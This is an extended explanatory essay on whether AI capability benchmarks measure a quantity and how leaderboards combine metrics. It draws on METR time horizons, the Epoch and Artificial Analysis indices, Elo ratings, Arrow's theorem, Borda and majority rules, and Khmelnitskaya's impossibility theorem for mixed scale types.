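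Doublings of the time horizon aren't an even scale either. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian adds that there is no reason to assume the relationship will stay the same for longer tasks.

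In METR's newest update, from November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Some were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America, but another doubling on the update's longer tasks may represent more or less progress than a doubling did in 2024.

### How the choice of curve sets the intervals

The Epoch index does not measure capability in hours, but the size of the gap between two models on the index depends on the assumed shape of the curve that converts capability into benchmark scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as 1 unit of capability, and a rise from 27% to 88% counts as 3.

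The S-curve has its largest effect near the ends. Going from 88% to 95% counts as about 1 unit, the same as going from 27% to 50%, although the first gain is 7 percentage points and the second is 23. With a straight line, the first gain would count for less than a third as much as the second. A straight line predicted Ho and colleagues' held-back scores about as well as the S-curve did, so their data gave little reason to prefer one set of intervals to the other. But the choice of curve can easily change whether the latest version of a model counts as a bigger advance than the one before it.

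A looser statistical model avoids the problem by assuming only that a more capable AI model does at least as well on every benchmark. Each benchmark can have a rising curve of any shape. Psychologists use a method of this kind called Mokken scaling. Suppose that three AI models score 27%, 50% and 88% on a benchmark, and the S-curve gives them capabilities of 0, 1 and 3. The looser model also allows capabilities of 0, 1 and 1.5, with a curve that rises more steeply after 1. Both versions predict the same scores, but the second advance is twice as big as the first in one version and half as big in the other.

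With several benchmarks, Epoch can rule out some of these alternatives by assuming that every curve has the same basic shape and differs only in position and slope. Any new set of capability values would then have to fit all the benchmarks at once. But this assumption is doubtful for tests as different as coding projects and image questions, and without it the scores can only be used to rank the models.

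A ranking of models still supports some claims about how much they improved. The advance from GPT-2 to GPT-5 was bigger than the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, because it also includes the advance from GPT-2 to GPT-4. This holds on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. The steps from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 and from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 don't overlap, so a ranking can't show which was bigger.

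### When progress seems to speed up

Claims about the speed of progress also require a scale with equal intervals. METR estimated that progress on AECI, an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, accelerated 1.9-fold, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Suppose an index rose by 10 points in one period and by 19 points in the next period of the same length. Changing the unit or the zero point would leave the acceleration at 1.9. But if each later point represented about half as much capability as an earlier one, capability gains would not have accelerated. If each later point represented more than an earlier one, they would have accelerated more than 1.9-fold.

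A capability index can start to rise faster partly because of new benchmarks. Evaluators design benchmarks to distinguish between current models, and since 2024 many new ones have tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Developers were training their models to improve at the same skills, so adding many of these benchmarks to an index makes it measure more of what the new models do best.

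Long tasks can also make steady progress look faster. If a model completes each step of a ten-step task correctly 90% of the time, its chance of completing the whole task is about 35%. If its reliability per step rises to 95%, that chance rises to about 60%. A 5-point gain on each step becomes a 25-point gain on the whole task, so a test that moves from short tasks to long ones can show acceleration even when the reliability of each step rises steadily.

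METR estimates time horizons from a mix of very short and longer tasks, so its estimates could have the same distortion as the Epoch index. The two measures are therefore weaker confirmation of each other than they seem. When METR (2026) changed its tasks in January, it considered the improvement worth a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". The recent acceleration could still be real. METR's conclusion also rests on other evidence, but outsiders can't check how much that evidence adds, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

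### Reading the index as linear

In its FAQ, Epoch treats the index as linear in capability, or at least in how impressive a model is, but accepts that other things people care about may not rise linearly with it. This approach has some merit because, on any one benchmark, the formula implies that an extra index point multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor whatever its starting score. Epoch also applies one rule to every model, which is better than letting each developer decide what counts as a big advance.

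However, the same gain on the index multiplies the odds of success by different factors on different benchmarks. With the slopes Epoch published, a gain of 5 points multiplies the odds by about 1.5 on WeirdML and about 2.9 on ARC-AGI. "Impressive" has the same problem as "capable", since nobody has shown that it comes in equal steps.

Epoch AI also suggests reading index values through the scores they predict on particular benchmarks. The actual scores of two 2025 models show why this is useful. At medium effort, GPT-5 nano had an index value of 139 and GPT-5 had 150. They scored 74% and 87% on a mock version of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and 7% and 25% on FrontierMath. The 11-point index gap meant a modest difference for someone with fairly routine mathematics problems, but a large one for someone with very hard problems, since GPT-5 solved more than three times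 as many of those.

### The practical meaning of task length

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed time horizons because the practical meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. Employers pay for work by the hour, so the length of task a model can complete may matter to them even if equal increases in hours don't reflect equal increases in capability. The claim that one model's time horizon is twice as long as another's is a definite claim about task length, and its truth doesn't depend on what "capable" means.

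Results on METR's tasks are hard to extend to other work. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It also found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. Its human completion times come from people with little background knowledge of the project, so an 8-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

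In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at an 80% success rate with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The horizons Naam estimated from Epoch index values were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These estimates aren't direct METR measurements, and the companies' tasks may differ in ways that make the comparison unfair.

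Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If that is right, the gap between horizons on the tests and at work was growing, so a doubling on the tests corresponds to less than a doubling at work, and a constant correction won't fix it. This is more serious than a constant gap, because claims about doubling would still carry over to the workplace if horizons there were always 33 times shorter.

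### Odds of winning

Preference ratings support claims about magnitude more directly, because their differences have a precise meaning. On the usual Elo scale:

odds that A beats B = 10^((A's rating − B's rating) / 400)

A 400-point lead in rating means 10-to-1 odds of winning, and a lead of about 120 points means 2-to-1 odds. The ratings have no true zero, so a model rated 1600 isn't twice as good as one rated 800. But each rating can be converted to a strength, 10^(rating/400), which is on a ratio scale. A model with twice the strength of another has twice its odds of winning against every opponent, and a model with zero strength would always lose. When ratings rise steadily, strength rises exponentially, which is the same contrast as between the Epoch index and the time horizon.

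Odds of winning are close to what people want to know in chess, where being good largely means winning games, but not in most uses of AI. Suppose two models write identical reports, except that one always misspells the client's name in the title. Judges might prefer the other model's report 99 times out of 100, which would give that model 99 times the strength. It would be only slightly more useful, though, because the name is all that someone would have to correct in the other report.

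The same method works with test scores if each correct answer counts as a win against the question. In the invented example, model A solves 98% of the coding problems and model B solves 94%, so A's odds of success are 49 to 1 and B's are about 16 to 1. A's odds are about three times B's, but a harder coding test could easily produce a different ratio.

### Michell's challenge

These disputes all raise the question of whether capability is a quantity, meaning that differences in it have definite sizes. The psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that psychologists assume the traits they measure are quantities without testing the assumption. He distinguishes the scientific task of finding out whether a trait, such as mathematical ability, is a quantity from the instrumental task of building a procedure that produces numbers. He thinks psychologists have mostly done the instrumental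 task.

Michell disputed the common reply that a statistical model's fit already shows that the trait has quantitative structure. He pointed to a paradox in the simplest of these models, the Rasch model, in which all questions have the same slope. If chance played no part, each person would solve every question up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it, and the answers would give only an order of people and questions. The model gets the sizes of the gaps between them from random errors, so data with less random error would give less information about those sizes.

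METR's data illustrate this worry. Fithian found that when an AI system tried the same task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. The type of curve METR uses would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent. Much of what looks like chance in the curve therefore comes from differences between tasks, and a different selection of tasks could change the curve's shape.

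Researchers can test whether ability is a quantity without assuming a particular curve. In 1964, Duncan Luce and John Tukey worked out what must be true of the data if two factors, such as ability and difficulty, combine by addition or subtraction. Suppose model P scores 60% on test 1 and model Q scores 60% on the harder test 2. Q's extra ability then exactly offsets the extra difficulty. If model R scores 30% on test 1 and model S scores 30% on test 2, S must be ahead of R by the same amount as Q is ahead of P. The two gaps should also match on any other pair of tests. If P scores 50% on test 3 and Q scores 50% on test 4, and R scores 20% on test 3, then S should score 20% on test 4.

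Evaluators could run this check on AI models far more easily than psychologists can on people, because a model doesn't get tired and can repeat a test many times. Epoch's full set of benchmarks would fail it, since their slopes differ and some models are ahead on coding but behind on images. A narrower set, such as coding tasks of one kind, might pass. If it did, evaluators could say how much better one model is than another at those tasks, but they would still need evidence that the same gaps appear in the work people want done.

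## Turning several rankings into one

When test scores show only which model is ahead, an overall ranking has to combine the separate rankings from each metric. Social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions, has dealt with this problem since the eighteenth century. Each metric's ranking of the models corresponds to a voter's ballot, and the leaderboard's rule for combining the rankings corresponds to the election system.

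An obvious rule is pairwise majority, which puts one model above another if more metrics favour it. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show how this can fail, using results from HELM MMLU. MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and HELM is a testing framework that records speed and output length as well as accuracy. The models are a few years old, but the problem does not depend on their age. Three of them had these results on Formal Logic, one of the subjects:

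| | Accuracy | Time | Output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 (best) | 0.49 seconds (worst) | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 seconds (best) | 2.00 bytes (worst) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 (worst) | 0.41 seconds | 1.00 byte (best) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. A buyer who always switched to the model that was better on two of the three metrics could keep switching forever. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

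Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This makes cycles sound more common than they are, because they searched every combination of three models and three of the six metrics, up to about 30,000 combinations per subject. In a separate test, pairwise majority gave a consistent order for 93.65% of 198,702 sets of rankings.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules have similar problems. With at least three models and two metrics, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

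| Condition | What it requires | A leaderboard that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every possible combination of rankings | Has no result when the metrics conflict in certain ways |
| Social ordering | The result ranks every pair, with ties allowed, and contains no cycles | Puts GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4 |
| Weak Pareto | If every metric ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking | Ranks a model below one that it beats on everything |
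| Non-dictatorship | No single metric always decides the order | Sorts models by accuracy and ignores everything else |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two models depends only on how each metric orders those two | Swaps two models when a developer releases another one |

The conditions conflict for rules that treat all metrics alike and all models alike. Suppose there are three metrics. Independence means that the ranking of two models can depend only on the vote between them, so the rule must treat every 2–1 vote the same way. Ranking the winner of each vote higher produces a cycle in the Formal Logic results, and ranking the loser higher produces the same cycle in reverse.

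The rule could instead call every 2–1 vote a tie. But suppose accuracy ranks three models in the order H, K, J, time ranks them H, J, K, and length ranks them K, H, J. H then ties with K, and K ties with J, so H must tie with J. Yet every metric ranks H above J, so the rule breaks weak Pareto. Arrow's full proof shows that giving some metrics more influence doesn't help, unless one metric alone determines the ranking.

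Leaderboards often break independence, meaning that the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. HELM, for example, used the mean win rate, which is how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen test. This produces the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that here gives a model one point for each rival it beats on each test.

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with three models and nine tests. Four tests rank the models 1, 2, 3, three rank them 2, 3, 1, and two rank them 3, 1, 2. Models 1 and 2 tie with 10 Borda points each. The example then adds a fourth model, which ranks between models 2 and 3 on the first seven tests and last on the other two. Model 2 now has 19 points and model 1 has 16, although the original three models are still in the same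 order on every test.

Gordienko and colleagues looked for such changes in real results. For each MMLU subject, they ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, they found an addition that reversed the order of two models already on the list. In High School World History, the added model, Llama-2, was less accurate than all the others. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude lost a place on time and GPT-3.5 did not. Claude fell from third overall to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.

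Supporters of the Borda count can reply that A's lead over B on a test is probably bigger if ten models fall between them than if none do. That is a fair point when the models are a representative sample, but a leaderboard contains whatever developers have released. A developer with many similar models could widen the apparent gap between two rivals on one test by submitting more models that score between them.

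### When the rankings fit on a line

Gordienko and colleagues argue that universal domain is a stronger condition than a leaderboard needs. Metrics follow fairly regular patterns. Larger models, for example, tend to be more accurate but slower. If the rankings have enough structure, pairwise majority can meet Arrow's other four conditions.

The best-known structure is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black described in 1948. A set of rankings is single-peaked if someone can place the models along a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others progressively lower in either direction from it.

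On MMLU's Human Aging questions, for example, the models can be placed on a line from a November 2023 version of GPT-4, through a June 2023 version, to GPT-3.5. Accuracy falls along the line, from 85.7% to 83.4% to 76.2%, while speed rises. The June version ranks first on output length, followed by GPT-3.5. Each metric therefore has a different top model, but the June version beats each of the others on two of the three metrics. GPT-3.5 beats the November version on speed and output length, so the majority ranking is the June version, GPT-3.5 and then the November version.

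When three models can be placed on a line, no metric ranks the middle one last. The models in the Formal Logic cycle can't be placed this way, because each comes last on some metric.

A similar argument works for longer lists, as long as the number of metrics is odd. If the metrics are ordered by where their top models stand on the line, the top model of the middle metric beats every other model. It ranks above any model further right on the middle metric and on every metric whose top model is further left, and together these are a majority. The same reasoning applies to models further left. The rankings are still single-peaked after this model is removed, so repeating the argument finds the model in second place, and so on down the list.

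Gordienko and colleagues tested how often this happens in practice, using 83 groups of models and 42 combinations of metrics, for a total of 3,486 settings. In 1,426 of them, or 41%, the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. Two other structures also prevent cycles. In one, every subset of the models splits into two parts, and each metric ranks all of one part above all of the other. In the other, no two metrics disagree about more than one pair of models. At least one of the three structures held on every subject in 1,620 settings.

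These figures are less encouraging than they look, because four of the six metrics measured accuracy and differed mainly in how closely an answer had to match the answer key. In settings with only accuracy metrics, the rankings were single-peaked on every subject in 411 of 415 cases. In settings that included time or length, this was true in 1,015 of 3,071, about a third. The results for sets of three metrics show the difference more clearly:

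| Metrics | Single-peaked rankings | Consistent majority rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for time or length | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, plus time and length | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The 99.94% in the middle row is probably so high because two nearly identical accuracy metrics together override the third. A consistent ranking of this kind depends almost entirely on accuracy. The bottom row is the best guide for a buyer who cares about separate qualities, and about one in five of its rankings contained a contradiction.

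Even so, with nine models and three metrics, 80% of the majority rankings were consistent, compared with 14% for random rankings. The three structures were rarer on OpenML, a collection of 80 datasets on which the researchers compared seven older machine-learning methods by accuracy, training time and running time. Only four of the datasets had any of the structures, but 40 gave a consistent majority ranking. On another 21, one method beat all the others even though the full ranking contained a cycle.

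When no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues recommend a shortlist, which is the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group. This narrowed the choice on 18 of the remaining 19 OpenML datasets. The user then picks from the shortlist based on their priorities. On Formal Logic, all three models would be on the shortlist, and a user who cared most about accuracy would pick GPT-4.

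### What each rule needs and gives up

| Rule | Information it needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Scores whose gaps are comparable across metrics | The use of rankings alone, so changing one metric's scale can change the order |
| Mean win rate or Borda count | Each metric's ranking of all the models | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Pairwise majority | The winner of each pair on each metric | A ranking without cycles, unless the metrics' rankings have enough structure |
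| Dominance | The winner of each pair on each metric | A ranking of every pair |

The Formal Logic results show how much the rule matters. Pairwise majority gives a cycle, the Borda count gives a three-way tie with 3 points each, and dominance leaves all three models unranked because each is the best on one metric. An average of the raw numbers would again depend on the unit of time.

In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) measured how sensitive different rules are to new models. They began with two random models from the leaderboard of GLUE, an older set of language tests, then added the other 28 one at a time and counted how many additions changed the order of those already ranked. Over 50 runs, the Borda count averaged about 8 such changes. Copeland's rule, which scores each model by the number of models it beats minus the number that beat it, averaged about 3.

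The mean score had none, because each model's average depends only on its own scores. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it, since it uses more than rankings. But the extra information has to be real. If a point on one test is worth more than a point on another, a plain average rewards the wrong things. (Metrics with different types of scale make this harder still.)

A test also counts for more in an average when its scores are more spread out. If every model scores between 90% and 92% on one test and between 20% and 80% on another, the second test will almost entirely determine how the models rank on an equally weighted average. Zhang and Hardt compare this to a dictatorship. When Rofin and colleagues replaced the mean with other rules for combining GLUE scores, the human baseline rose by up to 13 places.

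### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt also studied how easily the mean changes when a test gets noisier. If testers replace half of one test's answer key with random answers, the better models should still score higher on that test, but the gaps between them will be about half as large. In an average, this has the same effect as halving the test's weight.

In seven benchmarks that average scores, the researchers searched for the changes of this kind that would most disturb the overall order. In eleven that combine rankings, they searched for added models that would disturb it. The more a benchmark's tests disagreed about the order of models, the more these changes could disturb the overall ranking. None of the benchmarks did better than a simple trade-off between the extremes of one test copied many times and a set of random rankings.

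This is roughly what one would expect, since changing the weights affects the ranking only when the tests disagree. The search was for the worst case, so it shows how unstable a ranking could be, rather than how much it changes in practice. Benchmarks also shouldn't necessarily avoid diversity, because a benchmark whose tests all agree is very stable but gives a buyer little more information than any one of its tests would.

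### A composite index and its versions

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a current example of the mean-score approach. It combines very different tests, so its scores depend heavily on the weights it gives them. Version 5, from October 2026, weights its four categories equally.

| Category | Evaluations and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (15%), AutomationBench-AA (5%), GDP.pdf (5%) |
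| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (15%), the hardest questions of the physics test CritPt v2 (10%) |
| General | AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge and made-up answers (15%), HLE-Diamond (10%) |

Artificial Analysis chooses tests partly for how well they separate the leading models. In June it dropped IFBench because the best models had become too hard to tell apart on it (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September it removed GPQA Diamond, a science test, for a similar reason and added more realistic tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It also wants tests whose questions or answers are private, so that developers cannot train on them. Such tests made up 40% of the weight in early September and 60% in version 5.

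These are sensible reasons for including a test, but they don't determine how much weight it should get. GDPval-AA, a test of office work, had the largest weight in June, at 20%. Its weight was down to 10% by late September, and version 5 did not include it.

Small changes to the weights can change which model leads. In version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Opus was 4 points ahead on FrontierCode, and Astra was 4 points ahead on Terminal-Bench-Science. Moving FrontierCode's 15% weight to Terminal-Bench-Science would shift the comparison by 1.2 points in Astra's favour, about as much as Opus's lead. A laboratory that cares more about research than about software could reasonably prefer those weights.

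The index avoids the problem of irrelevant alternatives, with two exceptions. The first is AA-Briefcase, which uses Elo ratings that depend on the models in the comparison. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so that existing scores don't change. The second is the set of physics questions. Artificial Analysis started with 70 and removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts, so using seven different models could have left different questions.

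A change of version can have a much larger effect than a new model. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 just before version 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The earlier scores of the other three models below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

| Model | Score before version 5 | Score in version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |
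| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | 55 |

Kimi went from first of the four to last, and Sol overtook Argon. On October 24, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi had overtaken Astra on the index. Three days later, version 5 of the index put Kimi 11 points behind Astra. The new Terminal-Bench-Science accounts for about 4 of those points, because Astra scored 63% on it and Kimi 34%. HLE-Diamond, which replaced the original Humanity's Last Exam, accounts for almost 3 more.

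Both versions could be right. Kimi may have been better at the old mix of tasks and worse at the new one. It may also have done well on public tests partly because of its training, which would have helped less on the private tests in version 5. The index scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, which lead to different conclusions about how capable Kimi was in the first place.

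Scores from different versions of an index are not comparable either. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) made a minor update that left the rankings "largely consistent", and 51 in September under version 4.3. Anyone who compared the 63 with Opus 5.5's 58 in October would have concluded that the newer model was worse. Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time.

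### Leaving some pairs unranked

A leaderboard can avoid choosing weights by accepting a partial order, in which some pairs of models have no ranking. Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, point out that benchmarks usually aim for one complete order despite Arrow's theorem. A partial order drops only one requirement of a social ordering, that every pair be ranked.

Dominance is the simplest way to produce a partial order, but it leaves many pairs of models unranked. None of the six models that shared the lead in version 5's evaluations dominated another. Opus 5.5 was far ahead of Kimi overall, but dominance doesn't rank the two because Kimi led on one test. Adding tests makes such exceptions more likely, and a single lucky result can leave a pair unranked.

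The statistician Christoph Jansen and colleagues developed a less demanding method, generalized stochastic dominance, in articles from 2023 and 2024. It treats the tasks as a sample of the work a model might do. One model ranks above another if its results have at least as high an average value under every reasonable way of valuing them, and a higher average under at least one.

The earlier check for reviewers' grades, which compares two models' grades from worst to best, is a simple case with one metric. Now suppose models H and J each do two tasks, and both accuracy and speed matter.

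| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model H | 90% in 2 seconds | 70% in 4 seconds |
| Model J | 65% in 5 seconds | 85% in 3 seconds |

H is better on task 1 and J is better on task 2. But H's better result beats J's better result on both accuracy and speed, and the same is true of their worse results. So if the two tasks matter equally and a given result is worth the same on either, H has the higher average value however much a user cares about speed compared with accuracy.

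Knowing the size of the gaps can make it possible to rank models in more cases. If H took 6 seconds on task 2 instead of 4, its worse result would be more accurate than J's worse result but one second slower, so the order of the results alone would no longer rank the models. But if every second is worth the same, the second H loses there cancels the second it gains on its better result. H would still rank ahead because it is 5 percentage points more accurate in both comparisons.

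If H took 8 seconds on task 2, it would average 80% accuracy in 5 seconds, against 75% in 4 seconds for J. A user who cares mainly about accuracy would choose H, and one who cares mainly about speed would choose J. Jansen's method leaves this pair unranked because the data can't determine which user is right. In D'Ambrosio and Hedden's terms, the method treats a very wide set of functions as admissible and ranks a pair only when all of them agree.

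The method also produces a shortlist of models that no other model beats in this sense. Because a different sample of tasks might have given a different shortlist, Jansen and colleagues added a statistical test of whether a model belongs on it. A developer whose model passes can make the modest claim that no rival on the list is better for every kind of user. A long shortlist is little help to someone who has to buy one model, but a buyer who knows roughly how much a second is worth can narrow the set of acceptable valuations and rank more of the pairs.

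## Combining dimensions measured on different types of scale

The evidence about two AI models may well include a grade, a preference rating and a time horizon, which are measured on ordinal, interval and ratio scales respectively. A buyer can put a price on a second of speed because every second is the same length, but it is harder to say what a better grade is worth in hours, since the gaps between grades have no definite size. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) ask whether an overall comparison is possible when dimensions have different types of scale. One of their examples is a good life, where pleasure might have a ratio scale, the satisfaction of desires an interval scale and the contemplation of beauty only an ordinal one.

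### A tie that relabelling breaks

Suppose that reviewers grade model L "excellent" and model M "good", while L has a time horizon of 3 hours and M has a time horizon of 5 hours. Suppose also that the two models tie overall, so L's better grade exactly makes up for M's 2 extra hours. If the grades from "poor" to "excellent" are numbered 1 to 4, L's grade is 4 and M's is 3.

Grades carry only an order, so "excellent" could just as well count as 5. L would then have a grade of 5 and 3 hours, while M's values would stay the same. Neither model has changed, so they should still tie. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) gives a similar example from health surveys, where researchers usually number five answers from 5 down to 1 but could equally use 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

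But a model with a grade of 5 and a 3-hour horizon should rank above one with a grade of 4 and the same horizon. The model with the grade of 4 tied with M, so L should now rank above M. L cannot both rank above M and tie with it, so the original tie was impossible.

A trade-off between a grade and hours requires that exact ties be possible, even if they are rare in practice. Suppose L's "excellent" grade outweighs a 1-hour lead in horizon for M but not a 10-hour lead. If M's lead grows smoothly from 1 hour to 10, M must overtake L at some point, and there the two models tie. Since a tie is impossible, L's better grade must outweigh either any number of extra hours or none. On these assumptions, an ordinal grade cannot be traded against hours.

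### Khmelnitskaya's theorem

The argument about L and M is a small case of a general theorem. *Social choice with independent subgroup utility scales* (Weymark and Khmelnitskaya, 2000) proves the theorem for ordinal and interval scales, and *Social welfare functions for different subgroup utility scales* (Khmelnitskaya, 2002) also covers ratio scales. Both articles are about groups of people whose well-being economists measure in different ways. Hedden and Nebel apply the result to the dimensions of a single concept and give a simpler proof.

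The theorem sorts the dimensions into two or more groups. Every dimension in a group has the same type of scale, and comparisons within the group may be possible, but comparisons between groups are not. Time horizons on coding and on mathematics could form one group, for example, and reviewers' grades another. An aggregation function then has to rank three or more models completely and without cycles, under these conditions:

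| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The function works for every possible set of values |
| Pareto indifference | Two models with the same value on every dimension tie |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two models depends only on the values of those two |
| Weak Pareto | A model that is better on every dimension ranks higher |
| Continuity | If one model ranks above another, it still does after any small enough change in their values |
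| Invariance | The ranking stays the same under any permissible transformation of each group's numbers, and each group can have a different one |
| No dictatorial group | No group of dimensions determines the whole ranking alone |

No function meets all seven conditions. For a function that meets the first six, one group of dimensions determines the entire ranking, and the other dimensions do not even break ties. If the dimensions within that group are not comparable with each other, a single dimension determines the ranking. This result is harsher than Arrow's theorem, which still allows other metrics to break ties in the deciding one. Hedden and Nebel point out that it is hard to see how something could be a dimension of a concept if it never affects a comparison.

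Two simple fixes don't help much. An evaluator could reduce every dimension to a ranking, but this discards information and brings back Arrow's problem. An evaluator could instead treat the ordinal dimension as if it had more structure than it does, for instance by using Borda points as a measure of quality, but those points depend on which other models are ranked.

### When all the scales are positive ratio scales

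One important case escapes the theorem. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, studied ratio scales with no comparisons between dimensions. If no value can be negative, continuity and weak Pareto leave exactly one family of rules:

overall value = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

Here each x is a model's value on one dimension, and each w is a weight of zero or more. The formula ranks models in the same order as a weighted geometric mean. D'Ambrosio and Hedden apply the result to "large", since length, mass and volume are never negative. They add that the conditions don't determine the weights, so "larger than" is still vague.

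Which of the two invented models ranks higher depends on the weights and on how accuracy is expressed. With equal weights on coding accuracy and time horizon, B ranks higher, and A overtakes it only if accuracy has more than about 12 times the weight of time horizon. If the rule instead uses the average number of problems per failure (one divided by the error rate) in place of accuracy, A ranks higher unless time horizon has more than about twice the weight of problems per failure.

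When values can be negative, the geometric mean fails because two losses multiply to a gain. No other rule does better, and *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel 2023) gives a short proof of this. An example illustrates the first step. Suppose that someone rates AI agents by the money they earn for a user and the hours they save, and that an agent can also lose money or waste time. Suppose also that an agent that earns $100 and wastes 1 hour ranks above one that has no effect.

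The units of money and time are both arbitrary, but zero is the same in every unit. If the ranking must stay the same however the two columns are rescaled, an agent that earns $1 and wastes 50 hours must also rank above one that has no effect, as must every other agent that earns money and wastes time, however little it earns. The rest of the proof shows that one of the two dimensions then decides every comparison.

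A geometric mean can combine time horizons and prices because they are never negative, but it cannot include a grade. Khmelnitskaya found that several groups can jointly determine the decision when they have ratio scales, or scales on which only the zero point is arbitrary, but that groups with ordinal or interval scales cannot join them.

### Escape routes and their costs

An evaluator may be able to avoid the theorem's conclusion by relaxing any one of its conditions. One who accepts cycles can use pairwise majority, and one who accepts gaps in the ranking can use dominance. On coding, time horizon and grade, majority ranks B above A because B is better on two of the three, and it would do so even if B solved only 10% of the coding problems. Dominance leaves A and B unranked because each is better than the other on at least one dimension.

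Mathematicians have proved that each of these rules is the only one that satisfies a certain list of conditions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object to using these proofs to support the rules, because both lists require equal treatment of all dimensions. Fairness is a reason to treat voters equally, but not to give equal treatment to dimensions such as time horizon. Hedden and Nebel also think that comparatives are complete and transitive, though completeness is disputed.

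A buyer making a single purchase might only need to identify the best model, without ranking the rest. But "more capable" also has to apply to models that nobody would buy. Hedden and Nebel suspect that a similar impossibility theorem holds even for rules that only pick the best option.

Weak Pareto looks doubtful for qualities that are best in moderation, such as the length of a model's answers. Hedden and Nebel would keep the condition and redefine the dimension as closeness to the ideal length, which seems right.

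#### Lexical priority

A company could rank models by grade and use time horizon only to break ties. This is lexical priority, the same method a dictionary uses to order words by first letter and then by second. It violates continuity because the smallest difference on the first dimension outweighs any difference on the others.

If the company compares grades first, many models will tie because there are only four grades, so the time horizon will often matter. If it put time horizon first, a model with one extra minute would beat a model with a far better grade, and the grade would almost never count. Hedden and Nebel allow that lexical priority suits some concepts, and some philosophers of science do judge theories by their fit with the data before anything else. Lexical priority fails badly for other concepts, such as that of a law of nature, on the view that the laws are the best balance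 of simplicity and information. If simplicity came first, the laws would contain only logic, and if information came first, they would list every fact.

Some rules without continuity give no group strict priority. One of Hedden and Nebel's examples compares models first by their lowest value in one group, then by their total in the other group, then by their second-lowest value in the first group, and so on. Even under this rule, the slightest drop in the lowest value in the first group outweighs any gain elsewhere. Hedden and Nebel also show that, without continuity, no rule can both treat two groups symmetrically and always rank a model above any model it dominates.

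#### Extra information

The theorem assumes that only the values on the dimensions matter, but D'Ambrosio and Hedden describe a case where the kind of thing being compared might matter too. Agility could count for less toward a horse's athleticism than toward a basketball player's, so a horse and a player with identical values might not be equally athletic. Similarly, a long time horizon might count for less toward the capability of a model that runs on a phone.

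Hedden and Nebel answer that in such cases a dimension is usually missing. If long tasks matter less on phones, the dimension that matters may be how useful the model is for what people do with it, with time horizon only a rough substitute. This is plausible, but evaluators rarely know the fundamental dimensions, so in practice the weights they use will often depend on the kind of model.

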